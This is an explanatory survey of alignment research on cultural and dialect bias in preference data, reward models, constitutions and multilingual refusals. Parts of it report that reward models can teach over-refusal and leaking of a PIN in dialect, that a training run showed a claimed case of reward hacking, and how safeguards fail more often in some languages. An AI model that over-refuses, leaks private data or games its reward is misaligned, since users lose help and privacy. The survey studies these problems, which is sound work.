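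The countries' distributions looked much alike, so on everyday prompts most of the disagreement was within countries. This is evidence against regions having opposite preferences, like the two in the example, although more political questions might divide countries more. The main analysis also left out every case where someone chose the default answer, which usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so leaving those choices out could have hidden a difference between the countries. But Americans may have chosen it more often because they liked its style, since the survey can't separate style from values.

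Candidate answers are usually independent samples from a model. If a single answer has some property with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of four samples has it is $1-(1-q)^4$. If 4% of a model's answers to a prompt express traditional values, a set of four will include such an answer only 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also measured an average of 15% for traditional values, and 30% for survival values. Choosing each word more randomly didn't reliably help.

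Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

To test whether models learn values better from negatively correlated candidates, meaning answers generated to differ from one another, the researchers took opening prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o as a simulated rater that always preferred one chosen value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on its choices in four ways. When the candidates were sampled independently, the trained models expressed the chosen value hardly more than before, even with PRISM's original answers from 21 models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single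 model, the fine-tuned versions beat the original in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so its mistakes may affect the exact figures, but they can't easily explain why one set of candidates worked so much better. A developer who recruited raters from every country but showed them independently sampled answers would probably learn little about how their values differ.

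The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices in the same five countries.

| | Anthropic's early dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People giving feedback | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can compare different people's preferences on the same prompt. But in the dataset as a whole, most countries' preferences are recorded in their own languages, so a reward model trained on all of it could learn a separate norm for each language.

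### What happens to raters' disagreements

Raters differ in more than region. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated answers to prompts about gender from the same pool, so differences in topic could not explain differences between groups. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers.

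Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the rating scale. The regression also included country, but the main results list significant effects only for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Comparing raters by country alone could make a difference in who signed up look like a difference between nations.

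The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings, respectively. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so these results don't show that some groups give better feedback. A higher score means only that a group's preferences were closer to what GPT-4o-mini rates as emotionally aware.

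How developers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.039 for using only answers on which all raters agreed. Discarding information about disagreement seems to explain part of the difference. Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Averaging left only one rating per answer, as majority vote did, and still reduced toxicity by 0.229.

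The two-region example shows why a majority vote can be harmful. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each comparison and developers keep only the winner, the share for X rises from 62% to 68% and the reward gap from 0.49 to 0.74. With more raters per comparison, region B's preferences would almost disappear from the data.

### Building feedback from value surveys

Large social surveys cover the countries that feedback datasets miss. PLURAL uses the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and includes 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. They gave language models each person's answers to questions about how people ought to live. The models turned the answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply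 the respondent would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

The scenarios are all in English, so a model can't infer a respondent's country from the language. It could still use the place names and other local details that appear in many of them. The researchers avoided the question of how a model should detect a user's country by training a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

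The test used 900 workplace and everyday dilemmas to compare each model's average positions on nine cultural dimensions with the results of an independent survey of managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Real survey answers seem to matter in the training data. With 5,000 comparisons about India, data based on real respondents cut the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for data based on invented Indian personas.

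In blind comparisons with the original model, evaluators chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian result was too close to chance to be conclusive. The comparisons used the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the difference would be less visible in ordinary use.

However, the five trained models were very similar to one another. The average distance between them was only 18% of the distance between the real countries' profiles. Training directly on the preferred replies raised this to 30%, so the training method accounts for part of the lost difference between countries. The models' similarity also makes the reductions in error harder to interpret. Before training, the model's error for India was 1.30 points on a seven-point scale, while the countries differed from one another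 by only 0.49 points on average. Moving all five models in the same direction could therefore have brought each of them closer to its country. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles, such as the Indian model against Japan's, would show how much of the improvement was specific to each country.

PLURAL also reproduces views that developers may not want a model to adopt. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the data include a reply that argues for that view. Yet the trained models barely changed on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change. If so, a norm from earlier tuning overrode one from the survey, and developers would have to decide which should take priority.

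### Written principles instead of pooled ratings

Developers can choose a model's norms explicitly by writing them down. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers according to a list of principles. It also uses the list, in place of human raters, to judge which of two answers is less harmful. The principles are public, so people can object to them, but whoever writes them now has the influence that the raters had.

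Anthropic drew some of its early principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a later experiment, about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution, and a model trained on it showed less bias on several measures than one trained on Anthropic's own version. *Living constitutions* (2026) criticizes later changes to Claude's constitution, which now relies on its own ethical arguments for justification instead of recognised outside sources. The paper argues that this weakens the connection to users' values and makes the document harder for others to adapt. As an alternative, it sketches a Danish constitution that would begin with the values Danes ranked highest in a 2016 survey, including trust, freedom and the welfare society.

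Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* acknowledges that the constitution sets out values only at a high level and can't anticipate every value that comes up in conversation. The model has to interpret those values and fill the gaps with what it learned elsewhere, including in pretraining. This makes it difficult to tell which norms came from the constitution.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely, asking each one five times. Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice. For example, a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son had just come out. Claude answered these requests once without any mention of a country, and again with an opening line saying that the user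 was writing from one of 12 countries.

Claude's survey answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. This is partly because a country can average 10 on a ten-point scale only if every respondent answers 10, while a single person or model can easily give that answer. Many people probably share Claude's answer on any one of these questions. This limit on averages doesn't explain every case. On a question about income equality, Claude answered 2, while the lowest country average was 4.37.

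Naming a country hardly changed the values in Claude's advice. No country had a statistically significant overall effect, and in 75% of the cases with survey data to compare, the coded position didn't change at all. When it did change, it moved towards the named country's values 60% of the time. By this measure Claude had almost no cue gap, which is what a developer would want if the principle is that parents should support a gay son wherever they live. But a gay son in an Egyptian family may face legal dangers that one in a Swedish family doesn't, and good advice should account for them. The study coded the value position and style of each answer, so its results don't show whether Claude gave such practical warnings. Another instance of Claude did the coding, although a human check of 40 answers closely matched its results.

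### Can the study isolate the constitution's effect?

Pourdavood suggests that a constitution may push a model further than human ratings would. Ratings, he argues, pull a model towards what raters typically prefer, while a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory answer has no natural stopping point. This is plausible, but training on ratings can also exaggerate a preference. In the two-region example, reinforcement learning turned a 62% majority into an answer that the model gave 99% of the time, without any written principle.

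Pourdavood's additional tests don't separate the two explanations. Removing the survey instructions raised the refusal rate from 15% to 44%, but on the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without them, its positions were nearly identical. The instructions therefore didn't create those positions, but constitutional training and pretraining both remain possible sources. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar answers, though it comes from the same company and probably shares much of the same training. Pourdavood acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of the constitution, human feedback and pretraining text.

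The five-country study offers some evidence against a special role for the constitution. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from several companies with different training methods, and in English almost all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. A constitution therefore isn't necessary to produce this lean. It might still explain how far Claude leans in that direction, which the study didn't measure on the same questions.

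An experiment could test whether a model's norms come from its pretraining text or from later training. Researchers would train copies of one pretrained model on different constitutions, train another copy on human ratings, and ask them all the same questions. If a copy trained on a constitution written in Lagos or Dhaka gave much the same answers as one trained on Anthropic's, the pretraining text would be the more likely source.

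## How dialect and cultural labels change what training rewards

Researchers can test a regional cue more cleanly by changing the dialect than by changing the language. Two versions of an English sentence can share their meaning and most of their words, so a model's poor knowledge of a second language can't explain a difference in its results. Most of this research compares African American Language, which Black people speak in the United States and Canada, with the mainstream English that schools and governments treat as standard. Some papers call these African American Vernacular English and Standard American English.

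Early findings concerned toxicity classifiers, which flag offensive text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues showed that tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labeled offensive. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues reported that dialect changed what language models predicted about a person's character, employability and criminality. Models tuned on human preferences could show this prejudice without open hostility.

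### What reward models do with the dialect

If raters find a dialect rude, a reward model can pass that bias on to every language model trained with it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for such a bias. They used the 1,843 examples without code from RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They then made a dialect version by applying 20 rules to the prompts and answers. Ten rules change grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and ten respell words to match pronunciation, such as "deh" for "the". The better answer should still be better after these changes, so a reward model that scores answers on content should do equally well on both versions.

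All 17 reward models did worse on the African American Language copy. They picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, with losses ranging from 1 to 7 points, and the loss was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in mainstream English but reversed that order in the dialect copy, which would train a language model to give away private information. When the prompt asked how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom, another model scored the instructions higher in mainstream English but a refusal higher in the dialect copy, which would teach a language model to over-refuse.

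The public datasets used to train these reward models contain very little African American Language, which Mire and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation. But a flat penalty on dialect could also lower accuracy, even in a model that understood every word. Suppose a score is the answer's quality $q$ minus a penalty $c$ for each of its $n$ dialect features. The better answer then wins only if

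$$q_{\text{better}}-q_{\text{worse}} > c\,(n_{\text{better}}-n_{\text{worse}}).$$

The penalty cancels out if both answers have the same number of dialect features, but in several of the published failures the numbers clearly differ. The better answer is a paragraph full of respellings, while the worse one is "1234", "22.5" or a one-line refusal, which the rules barely changed. Some of the 4 points may therefore come from a penalty on dialect in the answers rather than from difficulty understanding them.

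Mire and colleagues measured dialect bias in reward models directly by comparing their scores for the same answer in mainstream English and African American Language. On the converted texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes (the average difference divided by its spread) from 0.44 to 1.03. The result did not hold for texts by real speakers. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language with mainstream rewrites, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no significant difference. The models scored these texts without a prompt to judge them against, which may have made the scores less meaningful.

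### Steering the reply

A chatbot could also answer people in the dialect they use. Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage this by pairing prompts in African American Language with answers in that dialect and in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream answer higher, with an average effect of 0.57, close to the 0.62 for prompts in mainstream English. The prompt's dialect made little difference, so a language model trained on these scores would learn to answer everyone in mainstream English.

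Even a slight preference could have this result, because reinforcement learning exaggerates it. With the same penalty strength as in the two-region example, if raters chose the mainstream answer 55% of the time, a model that initially used each variety equally often could end up using mainstream English 88% of the time.

Rewarding a chatbot for replying to dialect in mainstream English isn't obviously an error. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), Finch and colleagues found that speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. A developer could reasonably want a chatbot that understands the dialect but replies in mainstream English. It is much harder to defend a chatbot that protects a PIN in one variety of English and reveals it in the other.

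The steering may not come only from reward models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how well six language models predicted continuations in African American Language and mainstream English. After a passage in African American Language, all six still predicted the mainstream continuation better. The models differed more on a multiple-choice test. After a dialect passage, Phi-4 picked the mainstream option 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked the dialect option 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 chose about evenly. A model may therefore predict mainstream English better and still choose the dialect option on a multiple-choice test.

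### Following the dialect through the stages of a model

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for differences in how models handle mainstream and dialect text at each stage, from splitting text into tokens to scoring answers. Yang first used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to check that the paired texts meant the same thing. In MultiVALUE, which uses rules to convert sentences into five dialects, the similarity was above 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. For tweets in African American Language and their mainstream rewrites, it was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

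This rules out large mismatches but not small ones, because the measure also depends on form. In the test with tweets, machine translations into other languages scored only 0.53 to 0.87, while tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random scored 0.956, higher than the dialect versions. The check also covered only these two collections, and most of the later tests used a third, ReDial, which has 1,200 problems about algorithms, logic, maths and planning in both varieties.

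Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, produced about 0.07 more tokens per word for the dialect tweets than for the mainstream rewrites. In MultiVALUE, Appalachian and Chicano English also took more tokens than mainstream English, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. But Indian and Singaporean English were the hardest of the five dialects to predict, so a low token count doesn't mean that a model handles a dialect well. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token, was about five times as high for the Singaporean versions as for the mainstream ones, and about four times as high for the Indian versions.

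Eight models answered the ReDial problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In both settings, every model solved fewer problems when they were written in African American Language, with gaps of 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. With reasoning, the change to African American Language lowered GPT-5.5's score from 91.1% to 88.0%.

Awkward token splits might cause the accuracy gap between dialects. Yang tested this by giving nine models the same prompts one character at a time, without changing the models. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A simple classifier could still identify the prompt's dialect from a model's internal state just before the answer, with an accuracy between 86% and almost 100%. Information about dialect therefore remains in the model even without the usual token splits, although this doesn't prove that the model uses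 it. The test also can't remove any lasting effects of training on ordinary tokens.

A gradient is the direction in which training would adjust a model's weights to predict a text better. Yang compared gradients in nine models that had only been pretrained. When the same problem was written in the dialect and in mainstream English, the two gradients had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different problems in mainstream English. Deleting 15% of a text's characters changed the gradient about as much as the dialect did, with a similarity of 0.36.

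Yang argues that two texts with the same content should produce nearly identical gradients, and that these results show a model finds it harder to learn from the dialect. The premise seems too strong. In pretraining a model learns to predict exact words, so even one that understood both versions perfectly would need different adjustments to predict different spellings. The result does say something about how far learning carries over. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g(x)$ of one text, the prediction loss $\ell$ on another text $x'$ changes by about

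$$\Delta\ell(x')\approx-\eta\,g(x)\cdot g(x').$$

A similarity of 0.35 is positive, so learning to predict the mainstream version also helps with the dialect version. But for gradients of the same size, it helps less with the dialect version than with an unrelated mainstream problem.

For the last stage, Yang tested ten reward models, most more recent than those in *Rejected Dialects*. Each ReDial problem appeared in both varieties with the same correct answer. A positive difference means the model gave a higher score when the problem was in mainstream English.

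| Task | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The average effects were small, at most 0.25 in the units that Mire and colleagues used. The reward models also score on very different scales, so a few of them may dominate the averages. The direction of the effect varied between models as well as between tasks. A reward model built on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored the mainstream problems 0.41 higher on average, while one built on the instruction-tuned version scored the dialect problems 0.19 higher.

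Yang also used reward models to score single tokens as answers to a question about what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that reward models don't simply penalize dialect words. But this test doesn't hold meaning fixed, and "regardless" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English.

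### Why one penalty is uniform and the other is not

Mire and colleagues found a dialect penalty in every reward model they tested, while Yang found small effects that change sign. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yang changed only the dialect of the question, whereas Mire and colleagues also changed the dialect of the answer.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts preferences from the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes none of its predictions. Comparisons between answers to the same question therefore don't determine how high that question's scores should be relative to another's. Yang's differences are between two versions of a question, so they may partly reflect an arbitrary offset between the versions' scores. Nothing in training would give this offset the same sign in every model or on every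 task.

For the same reason, these differences probably matter less for the finished chatbot. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer is scored against the group's average. A bonus or penalty shared by all the answers therefore cancels out, while a penalty on an answer's own dialect remains because it lowers some answers' scores relative to others. This makes the bias that Mire and colleagues found the more likely of the two to change how a chatbot writes.

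The question's dialect could still do harm if it changed which answer scores highest. Neither paper isolates that effect, because Mire and colleagues' accuracy test changed the question and both answers together, and Yang scored only correct answers. A better test would change only the question and keep a good and a bad answer in mainstream English.

### What synthetic dialect leaves open

The uniform penalty appeared only on text produced by rules. Linguistics students who speak African American Language rated social media posts respelled by these rules, giving them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. RewardBench answers are mostly polished chatbot prose, which the rules can turn into something nobody would write. They changed "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" to "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which made a correct answer hard to read because dropping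 "is" ran two numbers together.

A dialect classifier also gave the converted answers a low average score for African American Language, 0.10, up from 0.06 before conversion. Texts by real speakers scored 0.39, and even the mainstream rewrites of those texts scored 0.19. The classifier was trained on tweets, so part of the difference is probably due to subject matter, but the converted answers clearly differed from what speakers write.

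The reward models may therefore have been penalizing odd spelling rather than the dialect itself. Misspelled mainstream text would be a good control. Yang used it for the reasoning problems, where random character errors and machine translation lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while African American Language lowered it by 3.1. So models seem to have trouble with more than the dialect's unfamiliar spelling. But neither paper ran this control on reward scores, and the mixed results on real tweets are a reason not to assume the result would be the same. Prompts and answers written by speakers of the dialect would be an even better test.

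### A test of cultural judgment

A change of dialect alone should not change a reward model's score. Culture is harder to test because some cultural differences should change the score. Good advice about table manners in Japan, for example, may be bad advice in Germany. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduced a benchmark for this called CARB, with 8,576 prompts in four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language use such as idioms. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

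The benchmark covers ten cultures and names each after a language. "Arabic" stands for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and "Spanish" for Spain and Mexico. The benchmark therefore confounds language with culture, and a reward model that treated all Arabic speakers as Saudis might lose few points. The researchers produced the wrong answers by giving language models reference material about the wrong culture. A reward model may be able to reject some of these answers just because they mention the wrong country's customs.

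The general-purpose language model Qwen3-235B, used as a generative reward model that judges answers by writing text, had the best overall score, 76.5%. The best classifier-based model, which outputs only a number, scored 73.0%. Reward models did well on safety and worst on values, where their scores also varied most between cultures. Values are hard to test with a single right answer because people within a country disagree so much about them, as the five-country survey in the previous section found.

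CARB scores seem to predict the results of training. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model, then tested each trained model on questions about culture. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark of general ability, explained less than 10%.

### Four edits to one answer

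A high score on CARB could still come from the wrong cues. To check this, the researchers took 100 questions about each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and edited the good answers in four ways. In one example, the question, written in Chinese, is which common beliefs about China are true, and the answer describes collectivism and close family ties.

- *Cultural content:* collectivism becomes individualism, and close family ties become personal space and independence.
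- *Label:* "Chinese people" becomes "people".
- *Language:* the answer is in Spanish instead of Chinese.
- *Wording:* the answer makes the same points in different words.

Only the first edit makes the answer wrong about China, so it should change the score most. The researchers tested five classifier-based and five generative reward models. The best classifier-based model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the two best generative ones, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, reacted strongly to the change in content and little to the other edits. The other seven reacted more to the surface edits, using the label, the language or the wording as a proxy for cultural fit. Country names can mislead chat models in a similar way.

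Size might explain the pattern among the generative models, because the two that do well have at least 70 billion parameters and the other three have 7 or 8 billion. It doesn't explain the pattern among the classifier-based models, where the best has 8 billion parameters and the one with the lowest CARB score has 13 billion.

Two of the surface edits, removing the label and changing the language, can make an answer worse. Without the label, a reader can't be sure that the answer is about China, and someone who asks a question in Chinese has good reason to object to a reply in Spanish. The researchers acknowledge that some loss of score is therefore reasonable. They argue that reward models should still be able to score such answers fairly, since a user may want a reply in another language. Rephrasing is the cleanest control, and it lowered scores the least.

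The researchers also measured the two types of model differently. For classifier-based models they used the score itself, and for generative models they used the probability the model assigned to the answer's text. That probability is bound to fall when a Spanish reply follows a Chinese question. On questions of cultural knowledge, it had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the judgments the same models produced when prompted directly. This makes it a usable substitute for direct judgments, but it may overstate how much generative models react to a change of language.

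The researchers also looked for signs that such flaws harm training. They used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that reacted more to surface edits, as the reward model for an 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward peaked at about step 100 and then fell, while the outputs became more random. The researchers call this reward hacking, but it looks more like unstable training. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without doing the task well, so the training reward should keep rising while real quality falls. Here the training reward fell along with the score on a separate test set.

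### Writing the criteria before the verdict

The proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a generative reward model to write down what someone from the relevant culture would look for in an answer before it chooses between two answers. The criteria might include politeness for a Japanese reader or directness for an American one.

Training uses GRPO with a reward made of two parts. The first is +1 for the correct verdict and −1 for the wrong one. The second measures how much the written reasoning $z$ helps. If $j$ is the correct verdict, with tokens $j_t$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers to the prompt $q$, this part is

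$$R_{\text{criteria}}=\frac{1}{|j|}\sum_t\Big[\log p(j_t\mid q,y_1,y_2,z)-\log p(j_t\mid q,y_1,y_2)\Big].$$

When the correct verdict is one token, reasoning that raises its probability from 50% to 80% receives a reward of $\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx0.47$, and reasoning that lowers its probability receives a negative reward. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the first part, and the written criteria became more erratic when they removed the second.

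The results below are average accuracies for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

| Reward model | CARB (%) | M-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained as a judge | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| RM-R1 7B, as released | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, retrained on the same data | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Think-as-Locals 7B | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Think-as-Locals 32B | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0 | 92.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter version of Think-as-Locals scored 16 points higher on CARB than the model it started from and outscored a model more than 30 times its size. Most of that gain probably comes from the training data, because RM-R1, an existing method for training reward models to reason, reached 75.5% when applied to the same examples, within about 3 points of Think-as-Locals. Nearly half of those examples were samples the researchers set aside while building CARB, so the training data closely resembled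 the test. On M-RewardBench, where the model had no such advantage, the gain was 3 points. Think-as-Locals also improved models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families by 7 to 9 points on CARB.

The researchers then repeated the four edits. After training, the change in cultural content influenced the model more and the surface edits influenced it less. The influence of the surface edits fell sharply when the model also had its written criteria.

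It is less clear whether locals would accept the criteria. The second part of the reward depends only on whether the criteria make the correct verdict more likely, so a crude stereotype that led to the right answer would earn as much as a real insight. People from each culture could judge the criteria directly. Testing the method on a culture absent from its training data would show whether the model had learned to work out what local people care about or had only learned more facts about three cultures.

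## How far refusals differ between languages, and what the differences measure

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests in English and to 15% of the same requests in Swahili. Safety training that works less well in Swahili could produce this gap, but so could weak comprehension, bad translation, or a grader that reads Swahili poorly. Misunderstanding can also lower the Swahili rate, since a model that replies with nonsense gives no dangerous help. Raw failure rates combine all these effects, so the threefold gap doesn't show that safety training works three times worse in Swahili.

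In 2023, several teams used such rates to argue that models are less safe in languages with less available text. Yong, Menghini and Bach, for instance, found that GPT-4's safeguards failed nearly 80% of the time when harmful requests were written in low-resource languages. Newer work tries to separate the causes, and its results are less clear-cut.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

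Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used item response theory, a method for scoring exams. An exam mark depends on the student's ability and on the difficulty of the questions, and the method estimates both from many students' answers to many questions. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. The probability of a safe answer is

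$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha[(\theta+\delta)-(\beta+\gamma+\tau)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula and the other symbols mean:

- $\theta$: how safe the model is in general;
- $\delta$: how much safer this model is in this language than in English (negative if it is less safe);
- $\beta$: how hard the request is to handle safely in English;
- $\gamma$: the extra difficulty of the language, for all models and requests;
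- $\tau$: the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language, for all models;
- $\alpha$: how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition.

Take a model with $\theta=1.3$ and a request with $\beta=0.3$ and $\alpha=2$. In English, the model answers safely with probability $\sigma(2\times1.0)$, or 88%. If another language adds a disadvantage of 0.9, the probability falls to $\sigma(2\times0.1)$, or 55%. This one result can't show whether the 0.9 belongs to $\delta$, $\gamma$ or $\tau$. With two models and two requests, all with the same English values, the three causes leave different patterns:

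| Source of the disadvantage | Model A, request 1 | Model A, request 2 | Model B, request 1 | Model B, request 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English) | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| The language ($\gamma=0.9$) | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Model A in this language ($\delta=-0.9$) | 55% | 55% | 88% | 88% | 72% |
| Request 1 in this language ($\tau=0.9$) | 55% | 88% | 55% | 88% | 72% |

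A weakness in one model and a problem with one request give the same average, so the raw rate can't distinguish them.

Even with a lot of data, if every request is harder in Swahili by the same amount, the formula fits equally well with a high $\gamma$ or with a high $\tau$ for each request. The researchers therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave most alike across languages, held $\tau$ close to zero for those, and assumed that most other values of $\tau$ were small. In simulations this method usually picked out suitable requests, but it did worse than random choice when half of all requests were harder in the other languages and none were easier. Similarly, if every model is less safe in Swahili, that could mean a high $\gamma$ or a low $\delta$ for each model. Locating a gap with these symbols also doesn't explain it, since a high $\gamma$ could come from scarce refusal training,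 weak comprehension or poor translation throughout.

### Where models fail most

The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English with translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, at up to four settings of randomness. Each of the resulting 61 configurations answered every request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded them. On a sample of 300 answers, its judgments of whether an answer was safe matched one human grader's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

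Across all configurations, English was the least safe language. Twenty-two of the 61 gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count models, and 6 of the 16 failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's model failed only about 3% of the time overall, so its ranking of languages depends on small differences. OpenAI's models often followed the pattern from 2023, with the most failures in Swahili or Javanese.

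On XSafety, another set of translated requests, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English. Eight of these were OpenAI's, and fewer were Grok's than on the previous set, so which models show the reversal depends partly on the requests.

The amount of text in a language still seems to matter, though it doesn't determine which language is least safe. After accounting for each language's general effect, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other languages. Models also answered repeated requests less consistently in low-resource languages.

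A model's general caution and the nature of the request nevertheless predict most refusals fairly well, even in a language the formula has no data on. When the researchers hid all the results for one language and predicted them from the other languages, the formula rated a random safe answer as more likely to be safe than a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and predicting from each model's overall safety alone gave 70.1%.

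Zhang, Patel and colleagues don't know why some models fail most in English. They suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently. If xAI trained Grok to refuse less, mainly with English examples, that permissiveness may have carried over only partly to other languages. Another possibility is that harmful requests work best in the language they were first written in, which was English for both sets. They object that this should affect every company's models, but it might matter more for models with weaker safeguards.

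### Translation and misunderstanding

Automatic scores of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, the gap specific to a request (a correlation of about −0.10). This probably understates the effect of translation quality, because the scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with native speakers' ratings, from 0.09 for Chinese to 0.29 for Bengali. But the native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions were also almost unrelated to $\tau$.

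Bad translation matters more in extreme cases. Seven of the 15 largest gaps came from a single English request about car theft. The Bengali translation turned it into a question about warming up a car, so some of the recorded failures may have been helpful answers to a harmless question. Requests can also lose their threatening sense when translated accurately. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for someone's American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

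Grok seemed safer in Bengali than in English, and a language cue explains its results better than a failure to understand the requests does. The researchers had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, and it found them in 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. With those answers removed, Grok was still at least 6 percentage points less safe in English than in the other three languages. However, the check counted every refusal as understanding, so it would miss a model that recognized only that a request sounded dangerous.

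### Models that look safe because they understand little

Misunderstanding has a larger effect on some models built for particular countries. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such models and ten leading models in ten countries, using one language per country. Language models drafted requests about each country's own institutions and platforms, rather than translating English ones, and native speakers selected which to use. The grading separated proper refusals from irrelevant or incoherent replies.

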